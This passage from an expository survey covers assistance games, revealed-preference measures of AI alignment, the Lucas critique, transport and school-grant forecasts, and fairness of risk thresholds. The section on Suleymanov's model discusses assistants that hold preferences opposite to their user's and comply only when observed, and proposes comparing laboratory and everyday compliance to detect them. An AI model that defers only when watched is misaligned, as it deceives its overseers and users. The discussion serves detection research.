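Assistance games are hard to solve, and earlier studies used games with only about ten possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built one in the video game Minecraft, where a person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see. There are more than 10^400 possible houses, and each correct block is worth 1 point. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm learned to do almost nothing, because most of its early guesses were wrong. Their algorithm, AssistanceZero, separately learns to predict the plan and the person's next move, then uses both predictions to search for useful actions.

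The assistant also needs a model of the person to practise with. The researchers recorded five people building houses and compared eight such models, including these four:

| Model of the person | Prediction loss (lower is better) | House completed after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Reward-maximising, trained with PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| Reward-maximising, trained with AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
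| Imitation plus planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The models that only pursued the goal were much too fast and predicted people's moves badly. The model that only imitated people predicted their moves best, but its small errors built up and it finished less of the house. Combining imitation of recorded human behaviour with planning toward the goal was nearly as accurate, worked at a realistic speed, and generally produced the best assistants.

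In simulation, the AssistanceZero assistant built 26% of the house and cut the simulated person's actions from 245 to 179. An assistant that imitated an expert helper built 3%. Real participants built the same house alone and with each of three helpers. They rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitating assistant 1.7 and a human expert 4.0. When someone removed one or two misplaced blocks, the AssistanceZero assistant often removed the other misplaced blocks.

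The researchers didn't run RLHF in Minecraft because they thought annotators would struggle to judge single moves, such as a step to the left, so the study doesn't show that assistance games work better than RLHF. The assistant also trained on houses whose plans the algorithm could check, whereas users' goals can rarely be checked this way. For language models, Laidlaw and colleagues suggest writing descriptions of many tasks and having a second language model judge whether the assistant completed them. The second model's verdicts would then be the kind of fixed target that assistance games were meant to avoid. They also suggest hidden software tests, which are harder to game but cover only part of what users want.

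### An assistant's own preferences

An assistant that makes decisions for someone leaves its own record of choices. Suleymanov (2026), in *A Revealed Preference Framework for AI Alignment*, uses such records to ask whose preferences the assistant follows. In his Luce Alignment Model, it follows its user with probability α and its own preferences the rest of the time:

P(i) = α × u(i)/Σu + (1 − α) × v(i)/Σv

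Here u and v are the weights that the user and the assistant give each option, like exp(U) in the softmax rule. Suleymanov calls the similarity of u and v "alignment" and calls α "compliance". Here is one of his examples with travel options added:

| Options | User's choices | Assistant's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Bus, train, taxi | 50%, 33%, 17% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| Bus, train | 60%, 40% | 47%, 53% |

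A single set of softmax preferences can't have produced the assistant's choices, because the ratio of bus to train changes when the taxi is removed. If the assistant were indifferent, as the first row alone might suggest, it would split evenly between bus and train in the second row. Suleymanov divides a measure of this change in the assistant's choices (1/45) by a similar measure that combines the assistant's choices with the user's (2/45) to get α, here one half. Removing the user's half of the first row leaves 17%, 33% and 50%, so the assistant's own preferences are in the opposite order to the user's.

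If the assistant always chooses as the user would, an analyst can't tell whether it shares her preferences or merely defers to her. The difference matters if the assistant later becomes less compliant, since one with opposite preferences could then do much more harm than one that shares hers. With the model, an analyst who sees only the assistant's choices can usually recover both sets of preferences when there are four or more options, but can't tell which set belongs to the user. Suleymanov suggests comparing compliance in the laboratory with compliance in ordinary use, to detect assistants that defer only when someone is watching.

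The paper contains no data from real assistants, and its method depends on the softmax rule. The user described earlier, who sees red and blue buses as the same option, breaks that rule. An assistant that copied her perfectly would break it too, and an analyst who saw only the assistant's choices could mistake the violation for a second set of preferences.

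## Predicting behaviour in a new setting

An assistant that copies its user in the laboratory may act differently in ordinary use, and people's behaviour also changes with their circumstances. Past behaviour is therefore least reliable as a guide for someone who plans to change those circumstances, such as a government designing a new kind of tax. Supporters of choice models say the models still work in such cases because people's preferences stay the same when the rules change.

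### The Lucas critique

Economists call this argument the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas's 1976 paper, but it is older. Trygve Haavelmo gave an example in 1944. Someone could test a car on a flat, dry road and work out exactly how its top speed depends on the pressure on the throttle. That relation would fail on a hill or after a change to the engine, and someone who knew nothing else about cars couldn't predict the new speed. Jacob Marschak applied the idea to economic policy in 1953. Lucas used it to criticise the forecasting models of his day, whose equations for spending and investment stayed the same whatever the government did.

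The argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. The patterns in people's behaviour depend on the rules in force when someone recorded it.
2. People's preferences do not depend on those rules.
3. Therefore only a model of preferences can predict behaviour under new rules.

Suppose a bus company charges 2 euros a ride or 50 euros for a monthly pass. A third of its passengers want to make 8 trips a month, a third 15 and a third 40. Only the last group saves money with a pass, so the records show pass-holders making 40 trips each. The company then cuts the price of the pass to 20 euros. The middle group buys passes too, and the average among pass-holders falls to 27.5 trips. A planner who expected 40 trips from every pass-holder would overestimate their travel by 45%, while one who knew how many trips each group wanted would predict it correctly.

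### How stable preferences are

The example works because the number of trips people want stays the same. A cheap pass might change that number, as the outrage clips changed the viewer's tastes.

A choice model's estimates also include the effects of whatever the model leaves out. If none of a city's bus stops has a shelter, the estimate of how much people dislike a ten-minute wait includes their dislike of getting wet. Once the company builds shelters, that estimate is wrong even though nobody's tastes have changed, because it depended on the old conditions, just as the 40 trips did.

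People's expectations also affect how they behave in a new setting. For example, a firm's response to a tax cut depends partly on how long its managers think the cut will last.

The word "only" in the conclusion is also too strong. If fares have gone up and down in the past, a planner can measure how passengers responded and apply the result to the next rise. *Using a Social Experiment to Validate a Dynamic Behavioral Model* (Todd and Wolpin, 2002) gives the example of using existing differences in tuition fees to forecast the effect of paying students to attend college. This method requires an assumption about how the response continues beyond the range of the data, but not a theory of what students want. The Lucas critique therefore applies mainly to policies unlike any in the records.

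### Danish car taxes

Danish car taxes are an example. Denmark has long had one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, and the rate has varied too little for past behaviour to show what a much lower one would do. Rawat and Rust describe a 2022 study in which Kenneth Gillingham and colleagues modelled how Danes own and trade cars. Gillingham's team inferred people's preferences from behaviour under the high tax, then calculated what would happen under other rates. They had to recalculate the whole market for each rate because used-car prices change with the tax. A lower tax on new cars makes a five-year-old car worth less, which affects whether its owner sells it.

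The model predicted that Denmark could cut the tax on new cars and raise the tax on fuel in a way that would make most citizens better off, increase total revenue from cars and reduce carbon dioxide emissions. Rawat and Rust compare crash tests to such simulations, which let a government test a policy before introducing it. But a simulation can't reveal a fault in the model that produced it, so researchers also have to compare the model's forecasts with what people did.

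### The BART forecast

The best-known comparison of this kind concerns the Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), a railway under construction around San Francisco in the early 1970s. McFadden (2002), in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*, recalls looking for an "acid test" of his new method. Official planners expected BART to carry about 15% of trips to work. McFadden's team surveyed commuters before BART opened, and its model predicted 6.3%. The actual figure in 1975 was 6.2%.

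Train, a member of the team, described the test in more detail in *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test* (1977). The researchers built the model from the choices of 771 workers who could drive alone, share a car, walk to a bus or drive to a bus. BART added three options, since people could reach a station on foot, by bus or by car. The researchers could calculate journey times and costs for each, but they had no data on how people would feel about everything else, such as comfort or safety. For these, they used the values from the buses, treating driving to BART like driving to a bus and the other two options like walking to a bus. They then applied the model to people interviewed after BART had opened.

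Train reports two versions of the comparison. The second leaves out walking to BART, along with the four people who did it. With the bus and BART options added up, the percentages are:

| Way of getting to work | Forecast, all options | Actual | Forecast without walking to BART | Actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving alone | 53.2 | 59.5 | 55.8 | 59.9 |
| Sharing a car | 21.0 | 21.6 | 22.9 | 21.7 |
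| Bus | 13.6 | 12.1 | 14.9 | 12.2 |
| BART | 12.3 | 6.8 | 6.3 | 6.2 |

The last two columns match the figures in McFadden's article to the decimal. The well-known forecast of 6.3% therefore appears to be the one Train calculated after removing an option that hardly anyone had chosen. Nobody could have known in advance to remove it. With every option included, the model forecast nearly twice BART's actual share, which was only slightly closer than the official forecast of 15%.

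The close match in the adjusted version is also partly luck. Four people made up 0.63% of the sample, so it contained about 635 people, about 43 of whom used BART. If the sample was random, BART's true share could easily have been anywhere from 5% to 9%.

Train's explanation of the errors is more informative than the headline figure. The model predicted that 7.5% of workers would walk to BART, but 0.6% did. One possible cause of the errors was the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the softmax property that produces the red-bus/blue-bus error. This property would make the model overestimate the total number of public transport passengers, and the model did overestimate it by 37%. But two models that relaxed the assumption still overestimated the total, by 35% and 22%, so the assumption was at most part of the problem.

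Train found stronger evidence for two other causes, an error about preferences and an error about constraints. When the researchers fitted a new model to behaviour after the opening, they found that walking to BART was less attractive than walking to a bus, for reasons none of their variables captured. Their data on walking times were also wrong. They had adapted the data from a plan for 1980 that included many extra bus lines, which made bus stops appear closer to people's homes than they were.

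McFadden concedes that the team was to some extent "right for the wrong reasons", because it overestimated both people's willingness to walk and their use of buses. The test shows that preferences estimated from existing options can give a rough forecast for a new one, but that the forecast depends heavily on which existing option the new one is judged to resemble, as with the car-share scheme on the second commuter's street.

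### A school grant in Mexico

Todd and Wolpin had a better test, because they could compare their predictions with a randomised experiment. In 1997 Mexico began PROGRESA, a programme that paid poor families if their children attended at least 85% of school days. The average payment, including some other aid, was 55 US dollars a month, about a quarter of family income. To evaluate the programme, researchers randomly assigned 506 villages to receive it or to serve as controls.

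Todd and Wolpin estimated their model from families in the control villages, and from families in the other villages before payments began. None of these families had received a school grant, so the researchers used children's wages instead. A child who goes to school gives up what she could have earned, so they could use differences in wages to estimate how families respond to the cost of schooling.

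Suppose a family earns 900 pesos a month without the child's help, the child could earn 300, and the grant for attending school is 100. The family has 1,000 pesos if she goes to school and 1,200 if she works. A family without a grant that earns 1,000 pesos and whose child could earn 200 has the same two options. If both families have the same preferences, they will make the same choice. An analyst can therefore predict how the first family will respond to the grant by looking at families like the second.

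The actual model is much richer. Each year, parents decide whether to have another child and whether each child up to age 15 goes to school, works or stays at home, taking the future into account. Todd and Wolpin report that the model's predictions of the grant's effects "track the experimental results closely". They then used it to study policies the experiment had not included, such as doubling the grant, paying it only in higher grades or replacing it with a bonus for finishing junior secondary school. They found a payment schedule that would raise schooling more at a similar cost.

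This is strong evidence for the method. Randomisation means that the families with and without the grant had similar preferences, so a failed prediction would have pointed to a fault in the model. The model also had to predict a response to something absent from its data. But the final survey took place in November 1999, before Todd and Wolpin wrote their paper, so they could have known the results while designing the model, even though they kept them out of the estimation. The test also concerns the same kind of village in the same years, and it does not directly assess predictions about the alternative policies.

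The prediction assumes that families treat a peso from a grant like a peso from a child's wages. This may be false if, for example, parents see the grant as money for the child. Attanasio, Meghir and Santiago (2001), in *Education Choices in Mexico*, built a model that allows the two kinds of money to have different effects. To estimate the difference, they needed data from families receiving the grant. A government that has not yet introduced a grant has no such data, so it must make an assumption about how the effects compare.

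The Mexican test included no rival model. Todd and Wolpin say that no model without preferences could have competed, since it would have had nothing to extrapolate from. They cite two earlier comparisons with mixed results. In 1982 an American company offered a bonus to certain workers over 55 who retired. Using data from before the offer, a model of workers who plan ahead predicted its effect better than a statistical summary of past retirements. In the other comparison, researchers used the careers of men aged 16 to 26 to forecast the occupations of men aged 27 to 44. The choice model was more accurate than the statistical summary for white-collar work but less accurate for blue-collar work.

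### Moving a model between groups of people

Neither of those contests included modern machine learning. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2023) compared economic models with flexible algorithms on one widely studied task, in which people looked at a gamble with two possible prizes and stated the certain payment they considered equally good. The data came from 44 groups of participants in 14 papers, with between 72 and 8,906 answers per group.

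One economic model was expected utility theory, in which people weight the utility of each prize by its probability. Another was a version of prospect theory with four adjustable numbers, two for how people value gains and losses and two for how they distort probabilities. The main flexible algorithm was a random forest, and the researchers also tried kernel regression, which predicts from similar cases in the data. Neither algorithm contains a theory of how people evaluate gambles.

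The researchers first trained each method on some of a group's answers and tested it on other answers from the same group. Both algorithms beat both economic models in 38 of the 44 groups, though not by much. On average, prospect theory's error was 1.06 times the random forest's, and expected utility's was 1.21 times.

Then they trained each method on one group and tested it on another. Some groups are harder to predict than others, so they divided each error by the lowest error that any of the methods achieved when fitted directly to the new group. A score of 1 means that nothing was lost by training elsewhere. They did this for every pair of groups and recorded the range from the 5th to the 95th percentile:

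| Method | 5th percentile | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Prospect theory | 1.02 | 2.62 |
| Random forest | 1.02 | 6.42 |

In the easiest cases the two methods were equally good, but the random forest's bad failures were much worse. These ranges cover 90% of the pairs in the data. For a group that nobody has studied yet, the researchers can guarantee coverage of only 81%, because the new group may be unlike the 44 they have:

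2 × 0.95 × 43/45 − 1 = 0.81 (rounded down)

This guarantee assumes that the new group and the others are as if drawn at random from the same source. Andrews and colleagues relaxed this assumption in several ways, and prospect theory's bad failures were still smaller.

The algorithms' errors in new settings don't seem to come from their flexibility, which could lead them to learn quirks of one group that don't apply to the next. The researchers tested this using a study of people in 30 countries, nearly all of whom had seen the same 27 gambles. When they moved models between these countries, the ranges of error were almost identical for all the methods. The random forest predicted the choices of new people as well as prospect theory did, but it did poorly on new gambles.

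Andrews and colleagues explain why with a small example. Suppose people value a 50% chance of 10 dollars at 3 dollars. Expected utility can fit this exactly with a suitable level of risk aversion, and a decision tree can fit it exactly by predicting 3 dollars for every gamble. Now suppose a second gamble pays 20 dollars with a probability of 10% and 10 dollars otherwise, and people value it at 11 dollars. Expected utility predicts just under 11 dollars. The tree still predicts 3, although the gamble can't pay less than 10.

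A further test supports this explanation. In three of the groups, every gamble had the same two prizes and only the probabilities varied. When one of these groups supplied the training data, the random forest's error was about 5.5 times that of prospect theory on average, compared with about 1.4 times in all other cases. The gap also narrowed when the training data came from three groups at once and so included a wider variety of gambles.

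So the economic models did better because of what they assume about how one gamble relates to another. The study doesn't directly test predictions about a change in the rules. Andrews and colleagues say that the periods before and after an event such as the opening of BART are unlikely to meet their assumption of a common source. To use their method, a researcher would need many past policy changes, each with a forecast and an outcome.

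### Predicting another driver

A robot can face the same choice between a model with goals and one without. *On the Utility of Model Learning in HRI* (Swamy, Schulz and colleagues, 2019) studies this choice for human–robot interaction (HRI) in a driving simulation. An automated car is in the middle lane of a three-lane road. Trucks block the middle and right lanes ahead, and a human driver is coming up behind, sometimes in the left lane. The automated car does best if it pulls into the left lane in front of the human, who will slow down to make room. To plan this, it has to predict how the human will respond to its movements.

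The researchers compared three main designs:

- A goal-based model uses inverse reinforcement learning to infer how much the driver cares about things like making progress, staying in lane and avoiding other cars.
- A neural network imitates the driver, as in behavioural cloning.
- A third design has no model of the driver at all, and learns by trial and error which of its own actions pay off.

The first two began with data from a human driving alone. The goal-based car could already pull in ahead of the human, because its model of the human included a preference for avoiding collisions. The network's data had no examples of the human reacting to another driver, so it predicted that the human would keep going, and its car waited and merged behind.

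More data did not correct this. Because the car never tried to pull in front, it never collected examples of the human making room, and the network went on predicting that the human wouldn't. The network matched the goal-based model only when it was trained on examples from a car that already drove optimally, and it still needed about ten times as much data. Even with several orders of magnitude more data than either, the third design never came close to matching them.

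The setup behind these results favoured the goal-based model, because the "human" was a program that chose its actions exactly as that model assumes and even had access to the automated car's plans. Swamy and colleagues therefore changed the simulated driver in eight ways that made the model wrong. One driver had blind spots, another planned only one step ahead, and an aggressive one tried to stay in front of the automated car. The goal-based model still did better at first, and the network caught up in most cases but did not overtake it.

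This happened partly by accident. The goal-based model wrongly predicted that the aggressive driver would slow down a good deal, so the car pulled in front. Over the few steps that the car planned ahead, this was a mistake, but over the whole journey it earned more reward than waiting. The prediction error had cancelled out the error from planning only a few steps ahead, so a more accurate prediction would have led the car to a worse decision.

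The researchers also trained the models on the original driver and tested them on the altered ones. The goal-based model generally transferred better, most clearly when the new driver was slower. It kept predicting that the driver would make room, and a slow driver leaves plenty of room. With two of the altered drivers, both models did about as well as before.

The results depend heavily on the task. In an earlier version of the study, the automated car came up behind the human and tried to get them to move over. Nearly any wrong prediction still led to the right plan, so the researchers designed a task in which the human's response would matter more. They expect a network with enough of the right data would usually do best in the end. Since no real person took part, the study can show how each kind of model fails, but not how often real drivers would cause those failures.

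### A test inside simulated economies

Xu (2026) turns the Lucas critique into a benchmark in *DSGE as a Structured World Model*. Central banks use DSGE (dynamic stochastic general equilibrium) models to simulate economies of households and firms that pursue goals. Xu generated data from eight such models, trained learning algorithms on data from one policy and then changed the policy. Nobody can run this experiment on a real economy, but in a simulation the right answer is known exactly.

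Xu first shows why an algorithm might fail. Suppose next year's economy depends on this year's economy, the government's action and random events. An algorithm that has learned this relation can predict the effect of a new policy by putting in the new action. But if the government always followed the same rule, the algorithm may have learned the relation and the rule as a single pattern, which no longer holds when the rule changes. Even an algorithm that separates them can fail if people's behaviour depends on what they expect the government to do. Predicting their behaviour then requires working out their best decisions again under the new rule.

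In the simplest economy, all the algorithms had prediction errors below a tenth of a standard deviation while the old government spending policy lasted. When spending became higher and more persistent, the errors of the most flexible algorithms rose to between 2.4 and 2.9 standard deviations, compared with 0.7 for a simple linear model. Fitting data from the old policy had not required the flexible algorithms to learn anything about an economy with that much spending.

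In an economy where the central bank began to react more strongly to inflation, however, the errors stayed at about 0.2. The new policy made the economy more stable, so it remained in conditions covered by the algorithms' training data. A change in the rules is therefore a problem for these algorithms mainly when it creates conditions outside that data, which fits what Andrews and colleagues found with gambles.

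Xu then used the economic model to generate training data from many different policies, keeping the total amount of data the same. In the spending example, this cut the errors to between 0.02 and 0.30. The range of policies in the new data included the one in the test, so the algorithms no longer had to extrapolate. Xu acknowledges that the experiment doesn't show whether the economic theory itself helped or whether any source of equally varied data would have worked.

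A more basic limitation is that the simulated economies follow the economic model by definition. If a real economy doesn't, data generated from the model could lead an algorithm to make wrong predictions with high confidence. Even a small departure from the true model can matter. When Xu replaced the true model with a standard linear approximation, the error in predicting the effects of extreme shocks was 0.80, compared with 0.37 for a small neural network.

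### Large flexible models

The algorithms in these comparisons learned from fairly small or narrow data sets. With enough varied data, a flexible model might be trained on so many situations that few would be new to it. In *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, Liang (2025) reviews evidence that economic models come close to the best achievable accuracy on some tasks, including the two-prize gambles that Andrews and colleagues used. They fall far short of machine learning on others, such as predicting choices between pairs of gambles, which Joshua Peterson and colleagues studied in 2021 with a very large data set.

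Marcel Binz, Eric Schulz and colleagues published a model of this kind, Centaur, in 2025. They further trained an existing language model on written records of 160 psychology experiments, in which more than 60,000 people made over 10 million choices. Centaur predicted the choices of new participants better than nearly all the specialised models that psychologists had designed for those experiments. It also predicted choices well when the researchers changed the story around a task or the task's structure.

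Some critics found that Centaur still predicted choices well after they removed the description of the task, which suggests that it relied partly on patterns in each person's earlier choices. Such patterns are a sound basis for predicting someone's next choice in the same experiment, but they can't help predict how people will first respond to a new tax, because nobody has yet made any choices under it. Other critics had Centaur simulate whole experiments, using its own earlier choices instead of a real person's. Its behaviour then differed systematically from that of people.

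Liang raises a similar doubt about using language models as substitutes for human participants. Under a well-specified theory, a person's choices in one situation limit what the theory can predict about their choices in another. Nothing guarantees this for a language model. It may have learned something general about people that keeps its answers consistent, but Liang wants evidence of that before anyone relies on its answers about situations unlike those in its training data.

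Early tests found that language models resembled people in many economic games, but the models were consistently more generous than the typical person and their answers varied much less than people's do. These tests used models from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may perform differently. The lack of variety would be a serious problem for a bus company simulating its passengers. Its forecast depends on how many passengers are close to switching to a car, and a model that gives only typical answers would miss most of them.

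### Combining theory and machine learning

Liang argues for combining the two approaches and describes several ways to do it. One is to keep the structure of a theory and use a neural network to fill in the parts the theory leaves open. Peterson and colleagues did this for prospect theory, in which people apply one curve to prizes and another to probabilities. The theory doesn't specify the exact shapes of the curves, and a network that learned them from data predicted better than the standard formulas.

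Giovanni Compiani and colleagues addressed the problem of red and blue buses by using machine learning to measure how similar products are from their images and descriptions, then putting these measures into a mixed logit model. This improved predictions of what shoppers would choose from a new set of products. The analyst no longer had to decide by hand which products were close substitutes, a decision that had caused trouble in the BART forecast.

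Theory can also be used to choose an algorithm's inputs, while the algorithm learns from data how to use them. Ori Plonsky and colleagues trained algorithms to predict choices between two gambles. Adding simple summaries of the gambles to the inputs, such as the difference in average payoff, reduced the squared error by more than 70%. Adding thirteen features from psychological research, including measures of regret, cut the remaining error by 37%. In principle, the algorithms could have learned all these features from the prizes and probabilities they already had, but they would have needed far more data.

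A third method, by Pirmin Fessler and Maximilian Kasy, averages a theory's estimates with estimates that ignore the theory, and gives the theory more weight the better it fits the data. This protects against a bad theory, but the data come from behaviour under the old rules, and a theory can fit that behaviour well and still be wrong about behaviour under the new rules.

Most of the evidence for these combinations comes from new cases of a familiar kind. Liang cites one study closer to the problem of a new policy. Michael Gechter and colleagues compared recommendations for school grants like Mexico's in places not covered by the data. Models of families' decisions gave better recommendations than algorithms without such a model. Liang says researchers need more evidence of this kind to tell how widely the advantage holds.

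A combined model can also lose that advantage in the parts it learns freely. Suppose a network learns prospect theory's value curve for prizes from gambles worth up to 100 dollars. The theory still specifies how to combine prizes with probabilities, but the data do not constrain the curve beyond 100 dollars, so the network could give a prize of 1,000 dollars almost any value. The standard formula raises the prize to a fixed power, which the analyst can estimate from small prizes and apply to large ones. Its prediction for 1,000 dollars may be wrong, but it follows from people's choices about smaller sums.

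## Fairness when people respond to the decision rule

When a court adopts a risk score or a bank adopts a credit score, it changes what people gain by obeying the law or paying off their debts. If the share of each group that reoffends or defaults stayed the same whatever the rule, there would be a strong case for applying the same risk threshold to everyone. But when people respond to the rule, as in the Lucas critique, there can instead be a case against doing so.

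### One threshold for everyone

The judge in the first section detains a defendant when r(x), the risk of a violent crime, is at least the cost of detention divided by the value of preventing a crime. *Algorithmic decision making and the cost of fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Pierson and colleagues, 2017) proves that applying the same threshold to every group maximises the value of the crimes prevented minus the cost of the detentions. If the threshold is 50%, the rule also gives the fewest wrong predictions about who would offend.

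A judge has only a score to go on, and it should at least be calibrated, meaning that in every group, 30% of defendants with a score of 30% would go on to offend. Corbett-Davies and Goel show that calibration isn't enough. If black and white applicants in the same neighbourhood default equally often, a bank that scores applicants by neighbourhood alone has calibrated scores. But if most black applicants live in neighbourhoods with high default rates, the bank could still refuse nearly all of them, including the creditworthy ones. The remedy is to use all the relevant information, which can include group membership. In Broward County, Florida, women who scored seven out of ten on COMPAS, a commercial risk score, reoffended less than 50% of the time, while men with the same score reoffended more than 60% of the time. A judge who ignored sex would detain some women who were less dangerous than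 men he released.

Even a perfectly calibrated score with a single threshold usually gives groups different error rates. Here are two invented groups of 100 defendants, with a threshold of 50%:

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Defendants with a 60% risk (all detained) | 20 | 50 |
| Defendants with a 10% risk (all released) | 80 | 50 |
| Would reoffend if released | 20 | 35 |
| Detained, among those who would not reoffend (false-positive rate) | 10% | 31% |
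| Released, among those who would reoffend (false-negative rate) | 40% | 14% |

Everyone with the same risk gets the same treatment, yet a harmless member of group B is three times as likely to go to jail. ProPublica found a similar gap in Broward County in 2016. Among defendants who did not reoffend, COMPAS had labelled black defendants as risky more than twice as often as white ones. Northpointe, COMPAS's developer, replied that a high score meant much the same for both groups. Both were right, and Alexandra Chouldechova, and separately Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, proved that when base rates differ, an imperfect score can't satisfy both kinds of fairness except in special cases. In *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, Lazar Reich and Vijaykumar (2020) work out when calibrated scores can still produce equal error rates at a given threshold, and find such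 scores for the COMPAS data. Meeting both requirements can mean giving up some accuracy.

The judge could also equalise false-positive rates by changing the thresholds. Bringing group B's rate down to 10% would mean releasing about 34 of the 50 people with a 60% risk, and bringing group A's up to 31% would mean detaining about 18 people with a 10% risk. Corbett-Davies and Goel suppose that the right threshold is 25% for Broward County, where police rearrested 21% of black defendants and 12% of white defendants for violent offences. They calculate that equal false-positive rates would require a threshold of 17% for one group and 31% for the other. They assign the lower threshold to black defendants, but this looks like a slip, because they conclude that the standard would be too strict for white defendants and that black communities would suffer from one that is too lenient, which only makes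 sense if white defendants have the lower threshold.

Better data on the group with more false positives wouldn't necessarily reduce them. In the same records, risk estimates ranked a random reoffender above a random non-reoffender 76% of the time for black defendants and 75% for white defendants, so they were about equally informative for both groups. When Corbett-Davies and Goel discarded information about black defendants, their false-positive rate fell, and it matched the rate for white defendants once the estimates for black defendants were right only 57% of the time, barely better than chance.

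In the 2023 version of their paper, Corbett-Davies, Goel and three co-authors extend the argument to college admissions. They prove that popular fairness criteria almost always lead to policies that a college could replace with one that improves both academic preparation and diversity. They also mention an Idaho bill that would have required equal error rates in pretrial risk scores but never passed.

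All this depends on r(x) staying the same when the decision rule changes. Corbett-Davies and colleagues call their measure "immediate utility" because it leaves out long-term effects, and Corbett-Davies and Goel list people's responses to the decision rule among the open problems.

### When the crime rate depends on the rule

Jung and colleagues model the decision to commit a crime. A court sees a noisy signal of what each person did, such as the strength of the evidence, and knows which group the person belongs to. It announces in advance how strong the evidence must be for a conviction. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the probability that the court convicts a guilty person, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the probability that it convicts an innocent one.

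A person who offends gets the proceeds of the crime and pays the penalty with probability TPR. A person who stays honest gets her legal alternative, such as a wage, and still pays the penalty with probability FPR. She therefore offends if

proceeds − legal alternative ≥ penalty × (TPR − FPR)

The court influences her decision only through the gap between the two rates. Convicting more guilty people deters crime, but convicting more innocent people encourages it, because honesty then offers less protection. Jung and colleagues derive the best rule as follows:

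1. Groups can differ in their proceeds, penalties and legal alternatives, so the same gap can produce different crime rates.
2. In every group, a larger gap leaves the crime rate the same or lowers it.
3. To minimise crime, the court should therefore make the gap as large as possible in each group.
4. The gap is largest when the court convicts on exactly those signals that a guilty person is more likely to produce than an innocent one.
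5. If signals depend only on what people did, step 4 gives the same threshold for every group, and so the same error rates.

Suppose that innocent people's signals follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and guilty people's follow the same curve with mean 2. The two curves cross at 1, so the best rule convicts anyone with a signal above 1. The alternative is to convict whenever the probability of guilt exceeds 50%, taking the group's crime rate into account:

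| Rule | Signal needed | TPR | FPR | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same signal for every group | 1.00 | 84% | 16% | 0.68 |
| 50% probability of guilt, crime rate 10% | 2.10 | 46% | 2% | 0.44 |
| 50% probability of guilt, crime rate 30% | 1.42 | 72% | 8% | 0.64 |

The second rule demands stronger evidence against members of the group with less crime. Someone whose net gain from a crime is worth 60% of the penalty will stay honest under a gap of 0.68 or 0.64, but not under a gap of 0.44. The court has given her a discount for belonging to a law-abiding group, which she can't control, and so weakened her reason to obey the law. (The table holds the crime rates fixed for illustration. If more people in the first group offended, the court would need less evidence against them and the gap would widen until the two settled.)

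So the single risk threshold, which was best when crime rates were fixed, now causes unnecessary crime, and a court that aims only to minimise crime will equalise error rates as a result. Jung and colleagues add that equal error rates have a practical advantage. A regulator checking for a common risk threshold has to identify the borderline cases in each group, which is notoriously difficult. Checking for equal error rates requires only averages, though the regulator does have to find out who was really guilty.

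### The cost to innocent people

A signal of exactly 1 is as likely to come from an innocent person as from a guilty one, so it does not change the probability of guilt. In the group with a 10% crime rate, the court would convict a person with this signal even though they are 90% likely to be innocent. If it judged 100 members of that group, it would convict about 14 innocent people and 8 guilty ones. Few legal systems would accept this, however much crime it prevented.

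The model permits it because the court's objective counts only crimes. Patty and Penn (2023) observe more generally, in *Algorithmic Fairness with Feedback*, that the designer in Jung and colleagues' model cares only about people's behaviour. A court that also wants to avoid punishing innocent people has to weigh wrongful convictions against the extra crime that a stricter standard of proof would allow. That extra crime depends on how many people in the group are close to offending, which can differ between groups, so equal error rates are then no longer best in general.

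Patty and Penn give a different argument for equal error rates, based on envy. A rule is envy-free if, before the decision, nobody would rather be judged as a member of the other group. Under the 50% rule above, an innocent person has an 8% chance of conviction in one group and 2% in the other, so she would rather be judged as a member of the second. Patty and Penn prove that if people's preferences don't depend on their group, an envy-free rule for yes-or-no decisions must have equal error rates. They link Northpointe's kind of fairness to a similar test applied after the decision. Unlike the argument from crime, the argument from envy doesn't depend on anyone changing their behaviour.

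### When the evidence differs between groups

Jung and colleagues name three conditions for their main result: people respond rationally to the rule, the court observes signals from every group at the same rate, and a signal depends only on what the person did. They consider the last two unlikely to hold exactly in most situations.

If behaviour doesn't respond at all, the gap has no effect on crime and the case for a single risk threshold holds again. The model describes a court judging a past act, whereas a pretrial score forecasts a future one. The model can still apply to a defendant's record, which partly reflects her earlier choices, but less directly than to evidence at a trial.

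Signals can depend on the group in several ways. For example, police might record more of what one group does (the next section covers biased records), so that its members, guilty or innocent, produce signals 0.5 higher than people in the other group who did the same thing. With a threshold of 1 for both groups, the court would convict 31% of innocent people in the more heavily recorded group instead of 16%, and the gap would shrink from 0.68 to 0.62. The best rule raises that group's threshold to 1.5, which keeps error rates equal across the two groups.

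Noisier evidence is harder to correct. Suppose that in the second group a crime raises the average signal by only 1 instead of 2. Three possible rules then give these results:

| Rule | FPR, clear evidence | FPR, weak evidence | Gap, clear evidence | Gap, weak evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Least crime | 16% | 31% | 0.68 | 0.38 |
| Equal false-positive rates | 23% | 23% | 0.67 | 0.37 |
| Equal gaps | 1% | 31% | 0.38 | 0.38 |

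Under the rule that minimises crime, the court now convicts innocent people in the second group twice as often. Equalising the false-positive rates weakens deterrence slightly in both groups. Equalising the gaps is much worse, since the court can do it only by weakening deterrence where the evidence is clear. Jung and colleagues prove that this ranking holds for a broad family of signal distributions. They suggest that a designer who finds such a conflict should look at why the evidence differs before imposing a fairness criterion on the final decision.

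Signals can also reach the court at different rates because police search some groups more than others. Jung and colleagues add to their model police officers who want as many successful searches as possible. The officers shift their searches towards whichever group has the higher crime rate until the rates are equal. The court should still aim for equal error rates among the people searched, but the searches may be badly distributed. If the groups respond to deterrence in the same way apart from their starting points, the officers' choice minimises total crime when each extra search prevents fewer crimes than the last, and maximises it when each prevents more.

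Mitchell and colleagues cite a related argument by the legal scholar Bernard Harcourt that basing decisions on predictions can backfire when people change their behaviour in response. For example, moving ten searches to a high-crime group might prevent two crimes there but lead to five more in the group that police now ignore. Arrests could rise at the same time, so the policy would look like a success in police records.

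### Stereotypes that confirm themselves

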